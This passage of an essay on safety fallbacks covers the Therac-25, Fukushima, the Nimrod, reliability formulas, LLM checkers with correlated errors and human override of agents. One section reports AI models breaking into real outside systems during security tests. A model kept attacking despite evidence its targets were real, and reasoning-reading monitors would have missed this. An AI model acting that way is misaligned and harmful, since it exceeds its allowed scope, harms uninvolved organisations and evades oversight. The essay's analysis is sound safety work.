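An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, AECL's first safety analysis did not include the software, although safety depended almost entirely on it. AECL did assign a probability of 1 in 100 billion to the computer selecting the wrong energy, but did not justify the figure.

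The older Therac-20 shared one of the Therac-25's software errors. When operators triggered it on the Therac-20, fuses blew and nobody received an overdose, but on the Therac-25 it contributed to deaths.

AECL's confidence also delayed the discovery of the cause. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the company blamed a switch, modified the machine, and claimed it was now at least 100,000 times safer. When another hospital reported a patient's injuries, AECL replied that neither the machine nor an operator's mistake could have caused them. A hospital that accepted this answer had no reason to stop using the machine.

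In 1987, AECL announced a hardware circuit that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and stop the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner point out that such a circuit protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. It would also have worked if the software had contained no coding errors. This matters because, they write, most computer-related accidents result from requirements that omit or mishandle some situation. They consider the Therac-25 unusual because coding errors were involved. SOTIF deals with the same kind of weakness in requirements.

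Designers still make this substitution, as Tesla did when it left the steering wheel and pedals out of the Cybercab. A backup can also lose its independence without anyone removing it. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25: 30 Years Later* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a machine would still appear to have two protections, but one software error could disable both.

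### Preparation that would admit the danger

An organisation may fail to prepare for a hazard it knows about because preparing would contradict what it has told the public. Investigators of the Fukushima accident called this the "safety myth". The government inquiry found that the power companies and the government were bound by "the notion that severe accidents do not happen" at Japanese plants, as quoted by Rappler. The International Atomic Energy Agency reached a similar conclusion, according to The Japan Times (2015).

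Nobuaki Terasaka, the head of NISA, told the government inquiry that officials avoided the phrase "absolutely safe", but answered that of course a plant was safe if somebody asked. This made it difficult to propose measures against severe accidents, because supporters of nuclear power would ask why problems remained after so many assurances, and opponents would ask what else the officials had failed to mention. Atsuyuki Suzuki, who had chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, said that winning local approval for a reactor took at least ten years, and that adopting newer technology in the meantime could mean giving residents a different explanation from the original one.

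NAIIC found that TEPCO opposed new safety rules partly because they would weaken its position in possible lawsuits. A company that installs a new protection in one plant may have to explain in court why its other plants lack it.

The inquiries disagree about what the people in charge believed. The Independent quotes the government panel as finding that officials at TEPCO and NISA "were convinced that an accident could not occur". According to NAIIC, both organisations had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. Perhaps different officials believed different things, or the same ones knew of the hazard without taking it seriously. In either case, a better estimate of the probability might not have been enough to make TEPCO prepare, since preparing would still have had legal and political drawbacks.

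The evacuation plans show the effect on people living nearby. Authorities planned for an emergency zone of 8 to 10 kilometres around a plant, assuming that the containment vessel, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material, would not fail. In 2011, about 150,000 people had to leave, many from well outside that zone. When the government ordered the first evacuation, within 3 kilometres, only 20% of residents in the plant's host town knew there had been an accident. Some people fled to areas with higher radiation because nobody gave them the measurements.

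### Safety arguments written as paperwork

A safety case should expose missing fallbacks, but it will not if the people writing it already assume the system is safe. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started in a compartment that had no fire detection or suppression system and that the crew could not reach in flight.

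BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had already drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave (2009) concluded in *The Nimrod Review* that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which he said turned the work into a "tick-box" exercise (quoted in Aerossurance).

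Thirty years of service is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the fleet had never had a dangerous fire in that time, Littlewood and Strigini's result would give only about an even chance of another 30 years without one, and an ageing fleet could do worse. The presumption of safety was only one of the causes. In a speech to the “Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference, Haddon-Cave added that budget cuts and a major reorganisation had distracted the ministry during those years.

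The failure of the Nimrod safety case does not show that safety cases are useless. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* objects that critics give this one failure too much weight, but acknowledges that it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented an accident. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case might have found the fire risk if they had started by assuming that the aircraft would catch fire, rather than that it was safe, and asked what the crew could do about it.

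An outside reviewer can also test whether an argument supports its conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, with access to some non-public material, and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim. A deployer therefore should not have used the words "very low" as a reason to omit a fallback, although METR's conclusion does not mean that the risk was high or that Anthropic's staff had treated the report as a formality.

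### Operators who stop watching

Many systems rely on a person to notice when the automation fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested how well people do this. In a simplified flight simulator, 24 volunteers, none of them pilots, steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to step in if the system missed a fault.

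For half the volunteers, the automation caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute period, 14 for some volunteers and 9 for the rest. For the other half, it switched between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. Volunteers with the changeable automation detected 82% of the faults it missed, while those with the constant automation detected only 33%.

A designer who assumed the higher detection rate when the lower one applied would expect people to overlook 18% of the faults the automation missed, when they actually overlooked 67%. The difference appeared after only about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, so the volunteers in the first experiment probably overlooked faults because of how they divided their attention, not because they were unable to see them.

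Real automation usually fails much less often than this. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. When people also had the other flying tasks to do, more of them noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

These experiments varied the automation's performance, not developers' claims about it, so they show that steady performance can make people less watchful but not how much a developer's claim adds to the effect. The claim is unlikely to make people more attentive. A product that works every day also seems to confirm the claim, even though a few months of success are weak evidence about rare failures.

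### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

A false assumption can weaken several protections of an AI system at once, as it did when Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside company. The testers told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration they didn't know about had connected it to the internet.

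Anthropic assumed that the environment was sealed, so it ran the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what they could do without them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The safeguards on Anthropic's released models would have blocked the behaviour.

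The assumption also made other protections seem unnecessary. Nobody had thoroughly checked every route to the internet before the tests began. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic later wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

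Monitoring every test may have seemed excessive because the failure was rare. In its first search, Anthropic found 6 harmful runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. But the harm affected outside organisations that had not agreed to take part. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic began looking only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Neither of the first two affected organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

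The models were a possible last safeguard, since they could have stopped when they saw evidence that their targets were real. One did stop, although it continued in most of the reruns that Anthropic later made from earlier points in the same test. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the false information in the instructions. It revised this explanation in September, after researchers had changed the evidence shown to Claude Mythos 5 to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing, and had been reckless. The false claim therefore gave the model an excuse, but probably does not fully explain what it did.

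The same excuse could have defeated one of the new protections. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic now tells its testing partners to verify isolation before every test and to monitor each test while it runs. It also asks them to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that no access exists. Such an instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, though the model may not obey it.

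### When removing a fallback is justified

Some fallbacks do more harm than good. In 1915, the passenger steamer Eastland capsized beside its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. The ship was already unstable, and its owners had recently made it more top-heavy by adding lifeboats and rafts, after the Titanic disaster led to demands for more of them. At Fukushima, some seriously ill patients died after badly planned evacuations. A fallback's harm and cost both count against its value, so the calculation becomes

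net value = r × H − cost − harm the fallback causes

This can be negative even if the developer's safety claim is false.

A fallback can also make people careless about the main system. On the Therac-20, the fuses protected patients so well that nobody traced the software error that was blowing them, and AECL carried the error over to a machine with fewer protections. The remedy is to record each time a fallback is triggered and find out why. The record is also the best evidence for deciding whether the fallback is still necessary.

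Airliners show how engineers can remove a protection responsibly. A two-engined aircraft once had to stay within an hour of an airport, so many ocean routes needed aircraft with a third or fourth engine as a fallback. From 1985, US authorities extended this limit in stages as measured engine failure rates fell, but every flight still needed an airport within reach. For routes up to three hours from an airport, the benchmark became about two engine shutdowns per 100,000 hours. At that rate, the chance that the remaining engine also stops during a three-hour diversion is about 6 in 100,000, provided the two failures are independent. To keep them independent, airlines avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines.

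The booking service from the previous section could apply the same reasoning to its override, which holds risky actions until an engineer approves them. Suppose the override costs $15,000 a year in staff time and delays, and a permanent loss of data would cost $500,000. The override is worth keeping if it prevents more than 0.03 such losses a year, or 1.5 per million tasks at 20,000 tasks a year. By the rule of three, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.5 per million, the company would need records of 2 million tasks in which the override never had to stop a harmful deletion. Collecting them would take 100 years, so the company cannot use its own records to justify removing the override.

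The answer changes if the company has well-tested backups that the agent can't reach. A deletion might then cost only $5,000 in lost business while staff restored the data, and the override would have to prevent three deletions a year to pay for itself. One year of clean records would be enough to show that deletions were less frequent than that. The company could then reasonably let the agent delete data without approval, as long as it repeated the assessment for each new model and kept testing the backups. It should still require approval before the agent sends customer data to anyone outside the company.

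## How to measure whether a fallback will work

The previous section calculated the value of a fallback as if it always worked, but a real one may fail. The backup may be empty, or the stop button may have had no effect since somebody changed the network. Oil refineries and chemical plants have ways to estimate how often a fallback will fail, because much of their safety equipment sits idle for years and then has to work immediately. Their methods follow IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic protection systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries.

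### Demands, hidden failures and proof tests

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank. A control system fills the tank, and if its valve opens by mistake, the tank may overflow. A separate system with its own level sensor and shutdown valve then has to stop the flow. Each such occasion is a demand on the fallback. The chance that the fallback does not work when a demand comes is its probability of failure on demand (PFD), so

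accidents per year = demands per year × PFD

If the control system fails once in ten years and the PFD is 0.01, the tank will overflow about once in 1,000 years.

The most troublesome failures are hidden. A shutdown valve that has rusted open makes no difference to normal filling, so nobody notices it until a demand comes or someone carries out a proof test, which is a deliberate trial of the fallback followed by any necessary repair. Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year and the tests are T years apart. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. It can happen at any point in the interval, so on average the valve then stays broken for half of it, and

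PFD ≈ λT / 2

If a valve has one hidden failure every 50 years (λ = 0.02) and someone tests it every year, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01. If nobody tests it for ten years, the average PFD rises to about 0.1, and the tank overflows once in 100 years.

A test may also miss some kinds of failure, which then stay hidden for as long as the equipment is in use. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a formula for this. If the yearly test finds 80% of hidden failures and the valve serves for ten years, the PFD is

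(0.8 × 0.02 × 1) / 2 + (0.2 × 0.02 × 10) / 2 = 0.008 + 0.02 = 0.028

The 20% of failures that the test misses contribute more than the other 80%.

A fallback can also be unavailable because it is being repaired. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, staff disconnect a pair of protective devices for a month whenever either needs repair. This adds 57 times as much to the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as hidden failures do, but it adds nothing if the plant stops during the repair. Similarly, a company that takes its agents' shutdown system offline for an update should pause the agents until it is back.

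Software can stop working when people change something around it, such as a password, a server's address or a model version. A fallback for an AI agent might therefore break much more often than a valve, but the company can test it automatically. If the fallback breaks twice a year, its PFD is about 0.003 with daily tests and more than 0.5 with yearly ones.

Engineers use the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for fallbacks needed less than once a year. For fallbacks needed more often, they measure dangerous failures per hour.

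### Why a second fallback helps less than expected

If one fallback has a PFD of 0.01, we might expect two to have a PFD of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The true figure is slightly higher even if they fail independently. When staff test both on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. Averaging over the interval gives

PFD ≈ (λT)² / 3

which is 0.00013.

In practice, the two rarely fail independently. A technician may set both sensors wrongly, or one power cut may disable both valves. The usual way to allow for such common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each device's failures affects all the devices at once. The PFD of a pair then becomes

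PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

With β at 10%, this is 0.00011 + 0.001, or about 0.0011. The second term, which represents common causes, makes up 90% of the total. A third device would hardly help because it wouldn't change that term.

| Fallback (λ = 0.02 a year) | PFD |
|---|---|
| One device, untested for ten years | 0.1 |
| One device, tested yearly | 0.01 |
| Two devices, 20% common cause, tested yearly | 0.0021 |
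| Two devices, 10% common cause, tested yearly | 0.0011 |
| Three devices, 10% common cause, tested yearly | 0.0010 |
| Two independent devices, tested yearly | 0.00013 |

According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), β is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher if the devices share their environment, design or maintenance. Field records suggest that engineers have been too optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommended values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with the 5% to 7% assumed in the industry's handbook. The installations differed widely, and some had no common-cause failures for certain kinds of equipment.

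### Six questions for an AI fallback

Few companies have the records to estimate λ or β for the fallbacks around an AI system. They can still find many of the weak ones by asking six questions:

1. **Does it share power, network, credentials, software or a model with the system?** Anything shared is a possible common cause. For the PocketOS deletion, which also destroyed the backups, β was effectively 100%.
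2. **Does it need the system's cooperation?** A stop message works only if the agent reads and obeys it. An agent that is malfunctioning may do neither, even if it stopped promptly in every drill.
3. **Can the person at risk reach it?** A shutdown panel that only the vendor's administrators can open is no use to a customer whose money an agent is spending on a Sunday night.
4. **Does it act before the harm is irreversible?** The tank's valve has to close before the tank overflows, and an alert that a person has to read would have come too late at PocketOS.
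5. **Is it exercised regularly?** The exercise should cover everything a real demand would involve. Restoring one small table does not show that staff can restore a whole database in four hours.
6. **What harm does it cause when it works, or when it fires needlessly?** A robotaxi that stops for safety can block a fire engine. If an alarm often halts an agent for no reason, staff may switch it off.

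A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, testing a stop button every day adds little protection if the agent has a password that can disable the button.

Designers can often reduce needless activations with little loss of safety. If either of two detectors can halt a system, one false alarm is enough to halt it. A system with three detectors can instead require two to agree. By Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas, switching to this design would triple the probability of failure on demand (PFD), from 0.00013 to 0.0004, if the detectors failed independently. If 10% of detector failures are common-cause failures, the PFD rises only from 0.0011 to 0.0013.

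### Meta's outage of October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide for more than six hours. Facebook (2021), now Meta, explained the causes the next day. A command issued during routine maintenance was meant to check the capacity of the backbone, the network linking the company's data centres, but it disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

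Another protection then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, stop advertising themselves to the internet if they cannot reach the data centres. This makes sense when one site has a bad connection. On October 4, every site lost its connection at once, so all the servers stopped advertising themselves, and nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

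The engineers' means of recovery depended on what had failed. The network they normally used to reach the data centres was down, and so was the "out-of-band" network, a separate route for emergencies. Without DNS, many of their tools for investigating outages did not work either. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where they needed extra time to get in and start work because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify. The company attributed this delay to deliberate security measures and did not say that doors or badges had failed with the network. It considered better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

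Facebook had practised for disasters by taking a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. These drills helped engineers restart services without a surge in traffic or power use that could have caused new failures. But they had never practised losing the entire backbone, so the drills had not tested whether the recovery tools would work without it.

Meta (2023) later described its changes. It now rehearses the loss of a region for each of its monitoring systems about every 30 days, on a date that software picks. A separate program feeds artificial data into the systems and checks that alerts reach an engineer. These are good ways to exercise the systems regularly, but losing one region is a much smaller event than the 2021 outage. Meta wrote that preparing for the loss of several regions in the same way would cost too much.

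The company also decided against a small backup monitoring system on another company's infrastructure, partly because engineers would not know how to use it well in an emergency. That objection is reasonable if nobody practises with the tool, but regular drills would make it more familiar. Even an unfamiliar tool that helped half the time would be an improvement in an outage like the one in 2021, because the internal tools would certainly be unavailable.

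### Language models as checkers

Many developers use a second language model to check the agent's actions. The PFD formulas above do not describe such a checker well, because they include only the times when a fallback is broken. A working checker can still approve a dangerous command because it makes the same mistake as the agent. Its PFD then depends on how many of the agent's errors it shares.

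Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta-factor model to this problem. Suppose two models are each wrong with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives the chance that the checker is wrong when the agent is:

PFD of the checker = p + ρ(1 − p)

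*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If the errors were independent, one model would miss 8% of another's mistakes. With the measured correlation, it would miss about 60% (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92).

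A weaker model can be a more independent checker. Small open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. On these figures, one of them would miss about 45% of a leading model's mistakes. It would also object to about a third of the correct answers, which would make it very hard to work with.

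The true correlation may be lower than 0.56. If the answer key is wrong for some pairs, accurate models will seem to make the same errors on those pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that random changes to the key made little difference, but they reported this check for the weaker models, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

Other studies have found that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting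 errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Adding more models does not remove the errors they share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model shows why there is a limit. If a shared weakness makes every checker miss the same 5% of faults, and each checker independently misses 20% of the rest, one checker misses 24%, two together miss about 9%, and any larger number still misses at least 5%.

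A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, though part of the gap must also come from weak models outvoting the best one.

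Programs written by people also share errors. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote versions of the same missile-defence program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), running 48 of the agents' programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

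Voting still helped, as groups of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. But one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs. Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake, which voting cannot correct when most of the programs in a group share it.

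*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos et al., 2026) found less overlap between models' errors. Three models read official web pages about nine chemicals and listed the hazards. On chemicals with more than one hazard statement, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, and the worst made 30. A majority vote failed once, fewer than the three or so failures expected if the errors were independent. Nine chemicals are too few to show whether the vote was better than the best model alone. The paper also points out that the software counting the votes can fail. If it failed on 5% of demands, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model.

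*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that buying a checker from a different vendor is weak evidence that it is independent, partly because vendors train their models on overlapping public data. It recommends measuring how correlated the models' failures are, and measuring again whenever a model changes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to choose candidates, using file compression to measure how much structure two models' writing shares. Among 38 models, the most different pairs had about half as much excess overlap in their errors as the most similar pairs. Because some excess overlap remained, this method can only narrow the choice of checker.

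The most direct test is to collect the agent's real errors, show them to the checker, and count how many it misses. By the rule of three, a checker that catches all 30 of 30 independent errors has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 10% with 95% confidence. Running a checker again is not a substitute, since Anthropic's monitoring for Opus 4.6 missed the same half of the simulated attacks in every run.

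For many kinds of harm, a different type of fallback will prevent more damage than a second model. A second model that missed 60% of the harmful deletions by the booking service's agent would prevent about 40% of them. Separate backups with the success rate assumed earlier would prevent 99% of the permanent losses.

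## Human override

The override designed earlier for the booking service holds risky actions until an engineer approves them. With many other overrides, the system keeps running unless a person notices a problem and steps in. Whether this protects anyone depends largely on how much time the person has.

### The time budget

To override a running system, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The system then needs time to respond. The override succeeds only if

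notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose an AI agent issues ten database commands a second and has begun deleting customer records by mistake. A reviewer who is already at the screen stops it in 30 seconds:

| Step | Time | Commands completed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 8 s | 80 |
| Understand what the agent is doing | 12 s | 200 |
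| Decide to stop it | 5 s | 250 |
| Find and press the stop button | 3 s | 280 |
| The system cuts off the agent | 2 s | 300 |

Training would not solve this problem. A reviewer who understood and decided instantly would still take 13 seconds, enough for 130 commands.

The company can instead give the reviewer more time. If the database only marks records as deleted and erases them a day later, 30 seconds is more than enough. This does not work for emails. Slowing the agent to one command a second would limit the damage to 30 commands, but would make its normal work ten times slower.

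Requiring approval before each command removes the deadline but creates a queue. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request can handle 120 an hour, but the agent issues 36,000 commands an hour, so checking them all would take 300 reviewers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared to be irreversible. If the same share applied here and only those commands required approval, there would be 288 requests an hour, which three reviewers could handle.

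### How long people take to take over

A human override fails whenever the person on duty responds too late, so designers need to know the range of reaction times as well as the average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control of a car travelling at 70 miles per hour in non-urgent conditions. Drivers who had only been watching the road took a median of 4.6 seconds, but their times ranged from 2 to almost 26 seconds. When drivers had another task to do, the median rose to 6.1 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26.

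People react faster in an emergency, but not necessarily better. In *"Take over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds responded sooner but generally made worse decisions.

A driver who has taken hold of the wheel may not yet be in control. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. An experiment that stops timing when the driver touches the wheel will therefore underestimate how long an override takes.

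In the first two experiments, the car alerted the driver to take over. A car that misinterprets a scene without detecting its error gives no such alert, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided. The times above therefore underestimate how long drivers would need to respond to the hazards that are SOTIF's main focus.

Having enough time to take over does not guarantee success either. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had a little over four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots noticed that something was wrong, but French investigators concluded in 2012 that they never identified the stall, although a stall warning sounded repeatedly.

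### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties, including taking over when the automation fails, which is often the hardest.

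Automation makes it harder for operators to take control. They lose skills they no longer practise, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the process like a beginner. They also lose track of the current state of the process, and if an alarm calls them in, they have no chance to catch up first. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

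When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or uses more information, an operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If an agent issues ten commands a second while fixing a bug, for example, a reviewer might watch the total number of records in the database, which should hardly change. A sudden fall would be easier to notice than one wrong command among thousands.

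Good automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also argued that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. A company that cuts its operator training budget when its AI agent improves goes against this advice.

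Some of this needs qualification when applied to AI agents. Bainbridge's operators had to run the plant by hand after taking over, whereas an engineer who stops a coding agent can often leave the work until the next day. The engineer needs less manual skill, but still has to recognise in time that the agent has made a mistake.

### People who approve an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, though it is often read that way. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. The important measure is the share of harmful requests that users approve, which can't be calculated from the overall rate.

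Users also become more likely to let an agent act without approving each action as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They were still supervising the agent, but by monitoring it rather than approving actions in advance, which works only if they can interrupt before the damage is done.

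Even experienced specialists can fail to override an AI system when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right classification about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

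Classifying a scan is a different job from approving a command, so the radiologists' percentages don't transfer directly to engineers. A company can measure its own reviewers by occasionally inserting a request that looks harmful but has no real effect, and recording whether they approve it. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The tests also give reviewers practice at refusing, which they would otherwise rarely get.

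Anthropic's auto mode replaces many of an agent's permission requests with a classifier, a model that decides whether to block each action. On a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. This is clearly an improvement for users who had switched off approvals altogether. For other users, it depends on how many of the 52 actions they would have approved.

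### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman objects when executives say that robotaxi companies' remote assistants, who are human staff, only offer optional advice, because an assistant may have to decide whether a traffic light is red. He argues that the safety of the combined system of car and assistant depends on four conditions, which we can also apply to a frontier-model agent.

A human override that relies on the system to ask for help can fail, because software based on machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A robotaxi, for example, may drive on when it should call an assistant. Agents have the same weakness, as the PocketOS deletion showed. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asks questions more than twice as often as users interrupt it, but that count does not show whether it asks at the right moments. The booking service's override does not depend on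 the agent asking for help.

Human override assumes that the remote assistant understands the situation. A live camera view may not show whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was struck by the car, so the assistant may need to review what happened earlier, which Koopman estimates could take tens of seconds or longer. An engineer supervising an agent may have hours of work to review, and the agent's summary will repeat any mistake it has made. An agent that has confused the production system with the test system will ask for permission to delete test data. The approval request should therefore show facts from an independent source, such as the affected system's name and record count.

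Human override works only if the person responsible has the time and authority to act. Some robotaxi operators may not let remote assistants move a car, because moving it remotely has its own dangers. An assistant may then understand a problem but be unable to solve it. Similarly, someone reviewing an AI agent's work may be able to close the chat window but not revoke the agent's passwords. A command that the agent has already started can then keep running after the reviewer stops the conversation.

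Someone has to limit the harm from the assistant's mistakes. If a car relies on the assistant to identify the colour of a traffic light and the assistant gets it wrong, the car has no good way to detect the error before it enters the junction. Training and monitoring reduce the number of such mistakes. For a database, separate backups give better protection, provided neither the assistant nor the reviewer can delete them.

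A company may meet all four conditions on an ordinary day and still fail when many systems need help at once, as robotaxis might during a power cut. Suppose one assistant looks after 20 cars, each of which needs a minute of help every two hours. The assistant is busy for ten minutes an hour, but if all 20 cars need help at the same moment, the last one waits 19 minutes. AI agents that use the same model could create a similar queue if an update caused them all to need help on the same morning.

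### The Cybercab

Tesla began carrying passengers in its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. The car has two seats and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. *Tesla Cybercab drops wheel, pedals and mirrors* (Ian, 2026) reports that invited users took the first rides and that Tesla opened limited public access the next day. Tesla had built roughly 1,000 of the cars but was authorised to run only 45 of them without a driver in Texas.

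In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards rather than approving designs before they go on sale. Tesla certified the Cybercab this way, and NHTSA opened an audit on the day of the launch. In the opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency asks how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply to the car.

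A week later, NHTSA demanded that Tesla answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). One request concerns a standard under which "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". In another, NHTSA asks whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and the agency gave it until October 30. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla replied but marked the entire file as confidential. NHTSA had announced no outcome when that report was published on November 6.

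Tesla's detailed legal argument is secret, but the company maintains that standards written for human drivers do not apply to a car that no human drives, and that it needs no exemption. Its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said Tesla had been "open and honest" with the agency for years about its plans, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

NHTSA agrees that the rules are out of date and is working on eight changes, including to the standards for brake pedals and mirrors. It insists that the existing standards remain in force until it has finished, and expects that individual exemptions may then no longer be necessary.

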